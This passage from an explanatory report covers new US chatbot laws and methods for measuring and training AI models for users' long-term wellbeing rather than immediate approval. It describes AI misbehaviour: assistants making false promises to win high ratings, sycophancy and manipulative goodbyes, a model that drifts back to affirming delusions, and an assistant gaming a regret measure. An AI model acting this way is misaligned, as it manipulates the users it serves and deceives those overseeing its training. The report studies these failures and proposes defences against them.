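California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some of these safeguards compulsory. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), this probably includes some general assistants as well as companion apps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* sets out the law's main duties. Companies must have a published procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis lines. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also say that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. From July 2027, companies must report annually on crisis referrals, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

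An earlier draft of the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) would have required companies to take reasonable steps against engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally, and to send all users reminders every three hours. The final law dropped the first requirement, which addressed companies' incentives. It kept the reminders, which have little evidence behind them, but only for minors.

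California will soon replace its rules for minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. Under the law, companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Companies that admit children must assess risks before a release, undergo independent audits, and turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default. If a child is in imminent danger of suicide, the company must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start in July.

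New York's law regulates more of what a chatbot says. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The law covers general assistants but exempts chatbots confined to uses such as customer service. Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) lists simulating emotions and using what a child confided earlier among the banned features. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when a young user leaves, much like the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

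The list also includes "flattery or sycophancy". Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks where ordinary encouragement becomes prohibited flattery. Research doesn't yet offer a dependable answer. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues tested struggled with such distinctions, and so did Cheng and colleagues' human annotators. A cautious company might make its chatbot curt with teenagers, including those who deserve some praise.

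These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm, and their scope may change. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, and that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

New York's law could also repeat the shock of August 2025 on a smaller scale. From 1 January, an adult who has not proved their age may find that a familiar companion no longer expresses affection or recalls what they told it. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) describes a similar earlier case, in which a sanction meant to protect children harmed vulnerable adults who used a chatbot. Companies can soften the change by telling users now what will happen and how to prove their age. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot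 safety bill* that companies must offer at least one way to prove age without government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

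## Measuring lasting benefit instead of immediate approval

A company that wants its assistant to improve people's lives needs a measure that rises when their lives improve. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI can see from its logs who returned, but it did not explain how it finds out whether people did what they came for.

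OpenAI has since published tests that come closer to measuring benefit. *LifeVal* measures how well AI helps people with everyday tasks, such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts to grade replies in realistic mental health conversations. Good replies presumably make good outcomes more likely, but grading replies can't show how a user was doing a month later.

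### Why return rate can't separate benefit from dependence

Suppose two people open ChatGPT every day for a month. One is learning Spanish, and the other can no longer answer a text message without asking what to say. Both have a perfect return rate, so that measure can't show which of them is benefiting. OpenAI itself says that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", and the same could be true of fewer visits.

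Researchers can find out what regular users gain from an AI assistant by having them stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked access to 36 services.

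Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and people in that group saw others in person more often. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Mood, general well-being and working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the study ended, the 14-day group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely. Its members said they were using AI less, but among those who shared their ChatGPT data, use did not differ significantly between the groups.

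Return rate would suggest that ChatGPT served these people well before and after the break, yet they were slightly less lonely during it. Other explanations are possible. Only 74% of the one-day group finished the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, and everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which people who depend on it for their jobs might refuse. Users may also reasonably accept a little more loneliness in exchange for help with their work.

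Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compared 2,192 Claude users by matching their answers to a March 2026 survey with their usage records. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports that the number of days people used Claude.ai had almost no correlation with their life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge or how capable they felt. People who used AI deliberately rather than out of habit scored higher on all four, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.36.

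These are correlations, so they can't show that deliberate use makes people happier. People whose lives are already going well may do most things deliberately. Benefits to some frequent users could also cancel out harm to others. But frequent users were not doing noticeably better, as they should have been if frequent return were a reliable sign of benefit.

### Asking users later

The simplest alternative is to ask people how things turned out. A company could survey a random sample of users some weeks after they asked for advice, to find out whether they followed it, whether they regret what they did and whether they are closer to their goal. The right delay depends on the decision, since a day is enough to judge a recipe but a change of career may take a year.

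Anderson and colleagues recommend opt-in follow-ups with users, first to evaluate assistants and later, if the answers prove valid, to train them. They suggest combining questions about the specific decision with established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale. The specific questions matter because a broad questionnaire can miss the benefit of good advice.

Regret and goal progress can both mislead, because people can regret a sensible decision that turned out badly or give up a goal because they realised it was a poor one. Randomly assigning users to two versions helps with the first problem, since bad luck should affect both groups equally. For the second, researchers can ask in the survey whether people still want what they wanted at the start.

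Low response rates are harder to deal with. Only 28% of the people in Anthropic's March survey answered again in September. In a hypothetical example, an assistant harms 10% of its users, and 15% of the harmed users answer the follow-up, compared with 30% of the rest. Harmed users would then make up only about 5% of the answers, about half their true share. The company can still tell which of two versions of an assistant is worse if the bias is the same for both, but not if one version leaves the people it harms grateful and keen to answer.

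### Ratings after a simulated outcome

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and trying bad advice on people is unethical. *RLHS* proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what happens after the conversation. Training has four steps:

1. A simulated customer asks the assistant about three products and decides whether to buy one.
2. A second model, the simulator, works out what the customer would then discover, such as that the television lacks 8K resolution.
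3. A simulated evaluator who knows this outcome compares two conversations and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the assistant's behaviour in the preferred conversations more likely.

The method differs from ordinary training in whose expectations determine the rating:

immediate rating: average value of the outcomes the customer expects
hindsight rating: average value of the outcomes the simulator predicts

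An assistant can raise the immediate rating by making false promises, because they change what the customer expects. False promises don't change what the simulator predicts for a given purchase, because its input doesn't include the assistant's claims. They can still lead the customer to buy the wrong television, but the hindsight rating then falls.

The researchers tested the models on 200 people, half of whom shopped with a model trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. The researchers scored each decision −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

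| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first model would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. But right after the chat they rated it as highly as the other one, so an A/B test based on those ratings would not have detected the harm.

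This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can change what a model learns, at least for shopping. The method is harder to apply to personal advice, because a simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution but can't reliably predict whether someone will be glad they left a marriage. If it overestimates how happy people will be after break-ups, training will reward the assistant for steering people towards them, even if the assistant never lies. The shopping training also had little effect on sycophancy in a separate test, reducing the rate from 68.5% to 66.7%.

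### Training on an outcome that arrives weeks later

Using real outcomes again makes it hard to tell which messages deserve credit or blame, because many may have come before the outcome. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after weeks of hearing it the user may have put off facing the truth. Rating each reply on its own would not penalise that.

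One proposal describes three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's view. The second uses a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their actual results, such as which left people with less regret.

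The prediction model can spread a late reward over a conversation using a method called potential-based shaping. In its simplest form:

reward for a turn = predicted outcome after the turn − predicted outcome before it

For the final step, the company replaces the prediction with the real outcome, which might be 1 if the user is glad and 0 if not. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of a good outcome at the start, 40% after the assistant asks an unwelcome question, and 70% after the user decides to talk to their sister. The user later says they are glad they did. The rewards are −0.10, +0.30 and +0.30, which add up to 0.50. The intermediate predictions cancel out, so the total is always the real outcome minus the first prediction. An assistant therefore can't increase its total by prolonging the conversation or making things look promising halfway through.

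This protection depends on collecting the real outcome. If the company saves money by using the last prediction instead, the assistant can earn reward by producing conversations that the prediction model scores as successful. Shaping also cannot help if the company chose the wrong outcome.

Netflix already trains on predictions of this sort, though for recommendations rather than advice. *GenRec* (2026) describes a system that ranks what to show each member. Because long-term measures are "noisy and delayed", Netflix uses historical data to estimate how strongly each kind of short-term engagement is associated with long-term outcomes, and gives more weight in training to the kinds with stronger associations. But if the long-term outcome is whether people keep subscribing, these estimates have the same flaw as return rate.

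OpenAI promised in 2025 to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, but it has not published an experiment showing the effect. No company appears to have published a trial in which it trained a consumer assistant on users' real well-being, measured weeks later. The best available evidence therefore comes from a shopping simulation and an entertainment recommendation system.

### A floor that approval can't offset

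Even a good measure of well-being can do little if a company combines it with approval in a weighted sum, because a large enough gain in approval will outweigh any loss of well-being. The company can instead set a minimum standard of well-being and choose the version users like best among those that meet it. Anderson and colleagues propose something similar, asking companies to set explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation.

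In the earlier café example, the honest answer scored 0.80 on quality and the flattering one scored 0.60. Requiring every answer to score at least 0.70 would rule out the flattering one, however much users liked it. Requiring only an average of at least 0.70 would allow up to half of the answers to be flattering, because an even split between 0.80 and 0.60 averages 0.70.

Averages across users have the same weakness, as the simulation with 2% exploitable users showed, so the floor also has to hold separately for groups at higher risk. Faisal reports that in the Anthropic survey, people's rating of how capable they felt fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale between March and September, but by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24. In the same group, 25% thought that one of their skills had deteriorated because of AI, against 7% of those aged 45 or older. Anthropic found that increased use of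 Claude did not explain the fall, and starting a new school year or job may have contributed. Even so, a company that looked only at the overall figure would probably have missed the larger fall among younger users.

A company should choose the groups before it sees the results. If it tests 20 groups independently at the usual 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Someone who wants to launch can then dismiss a real warning as another false alarm.

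### How many users a launch test needs

Suppose that a company compares a new version with the old one before launch. At 5% significance, the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. With 80% power, it detects a real difference of the expected size 80% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users whom the old and new versions harm, the number needed in each group is approximately

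n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power.

| Share of users harmed | Extra people harmed among 1.2 billion users | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.1% to 0.2% | 1.2 million | About 23,500 |
| Rises from 0.1% to 0.11% | 120,000 | About 1.6 million |

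The second increase is a tenth as large but takes about 70 times as many users to detect, because the sample-size formula squares the difference. OpenAI could run that test on less than 0.3% of its users, but a start-up with a million users could not run it, nor could any university.

These numbers assume that the company can tell exactly who came to harm. If it uses a detector that catches 99% of cases but also flags 1% of everyone else, the first test needs about 185,000 users in each group instead of 23,500. If it relies on a survey that 28% of people answer, the second test needs almost 6 million invitations per group, even if the people who answer are representative of all users.

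Focusing on vulnerable users can save much of this work. Suppose only 2% of users are at risk of harm, and the new version raises their risk from 5% to 10%. Across all users, the rate still rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, but among vulnerable users alone, about 430 in each group are enough to detect the increase. The company would still need to give the new version to roughly 21,500 people to include that many vulnerable users, but it could send detailed follow-ups to only those 430. This works only if the company can reliably identify vulnerable users.

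A small test can also give false reassurance. With 5,000 users per group, a company would expect five harmed users in one group and ten in the other, and by the same formula it would detect the doubling only about a quarter of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" would then be weak evidence of safety. A better rule is to decide in advance how large an increase in harm would be unacceptable, and to launch only if the test rules out an increase that large.

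### An assistant that users can ask to challenge them

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one widely accessible mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and companies would continue ordinary training on preferences for tasks such as coding and summarising.

In the new mode, the user would choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters. If someone asks at midnight for help with a resignation letter, the concierge might write it and the collaborator might go through the pros and cons. The coach might point out that the user had planned to save three months' rent first, and ask what has changed.

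The assistant would briefly explain any objection, citing the user's own goals or evidence, and the user could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles. It would also watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. It would first mention the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different role, and would suggest outside help only if matters got worse. Companies would publish what each mode optimises for and repeat the tests after every major update.

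Anderson and colleagues disagree with people who think product features like these would be enough without changing how companies train the model. They argue that a model trained for approval will keep counteracting the features. Their argument fits the finding that a model told to be honest about a user's delusions drifted back to affirming them within a few turns.

The mode is only a proposal, so nobody knows how many people would choose the coach or whether it would help them. Comparing those who chose it with everyone else would be misleading, because people who ask for a challenge probably differ from people who don't. A company could instead invite a random half of its users and compare everyone it invited with everyone it didn't. Suppose 10% of those invited accepted and nobody else had access. If the invitation alone had no effect, the company could estimate the coach's effect on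 those who accepted by dividing the difference between the groups by 0.10. But that difference would be only a tenth of the effect on actual users, so the test would need 100 times as many people as one in which everyone invited accepted.

### Gaming and privacy

Any new measure can become a target too. An assistant trained to reduce regret might talk people out of every risky decision, or persuade them afterwards that things had gone well. One trained to increase people's progress towards their goals might encourage them to set easy goals. Follow-up surveys also miss harm that people never recognise. For example, the Claude users who gave a thumbs-up after adopting a false belief might be just as satisfied a month later.

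Companies can make it harder for a model to improve users' survey answers without improving their well-being by combining several measures and keeping at least one out of training. If reported regret falls while an independent measure, such as time spent with friends, gets worse, the model may have learned to influence only the answers. This can't detect every problem, but it avoids using the same ratings for both training and testing.

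Following people for weeks also raises privacy concerns, especially when they have discussed their health or marriage. Anderson and colleagues accept this and want companies to collect as little as possible, and only from people who agree. How much a company needs depends on how it uses the answers. It can compare two versions of an assistant without reading any conversations, because it needs to know only which version each person had and how they answered. Training on the answers requires connecting them to what the assistant said, which is a good reason to start with evaluation.

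Researchers outside the companies can also study conversations. Anthropic let three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each analyse roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 through a tool designed to preserve privacy. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that could help people misuse Claude. Such access makes it harder for a company to hide bad results, but the conversations don't show what happened to people afterwards.

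### Paternalism, and who decides what well-being is

The objection from paternalism is that a company should not decide what is good for adults, and that an assistant built on such decisions will moralise. The anger over GPT-5 suggests that people resent an assistant that becomes less agreeable without their consent. Anderson and colleagues respond that users should be given choices, reasons and the right to overrule decisions made for them. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and app design still influence what people choose. They want outsiders to audit these too.

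An assistant trained on approval also steers people, usually without telling them, towards whatever past raters liked. And much of what a better assistant would do isn't paternalistic. For example, telling a café owner that their plan omits rent gives them more information and leaves the decision to them. Paternalism becomes a serious concern when the assistant withholds help or keeps pressing after the user has decided. Either may be justified when someone's life is in danger, but seldom when they want to send an unwise text.

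If users can overrule the assistant, someone who wants to send an angry text can instantly switch it from coaching them to simply carrying out their requests. Users could accept a limit in advance, for example by asking the assistant to wait until morning before drafting messages to a former partner. The limit would then be their own earlier decision, not the company's.

People also disagree about what well-being is. In Zhao's experiment, giving up AI made people less lonely but no happier, so a judgement of ChatGPT depends on whether loneliness or happiness matters more. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues faced the same difficulty in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which tested ten models on 809 measures of behaviour in simulated conversations. The models' ranking changed with the weight given to each measure and with the user's age.

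A company can avoid some of this disagreement by publishing the measures separately instead of combining them into one score. It can also focus on harm, since people who disagree about what makes a good life may still agree that an assistant shouldn't encourage delusions. Focusing on harm would also address the larger differences between products, since the ten models' scores spanned 38.6 percentage points for avoiding undesirable behaviour and 15.9 points for showing desirable behaviour.

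### People who would never opt in

An opt-in mode will probably miss many of the people who need it most. Someone who believes that a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy to them is unlikely to ask it to act as a coach. Ibrahim and colleagues found that many other people prefer a sycophantic assistant.

*Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude* (Bonifacic, 2026) compares Anthropic's Reflect dashboard to a phone's screen-time tool. The dashboard shows people what they use Claude for and when, and asks questions such as what they would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster (InternetUA, *Дзеркало звичок. У Claude з’явилася функція Reflect із персональною статистикою користування*, 2026). People can set quiet hours and break reminders or turn them off. Such a tool will appeal most to people who already think about their habits. In Anthropic's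 survey, the youngest users were the least deliberate in how they used AI, so they may be among the least likely to open the dashboard.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that the assistant offer a different role when it detects a worrying pattern. That would reach some of these people, but they could decline. Companies can let users choose whether they want a coach, but every mode, including the default, has to meet the same minimum standard on delusions, self-harm and manipulation. Users who decline the offer or never open the settings would then still be protected.
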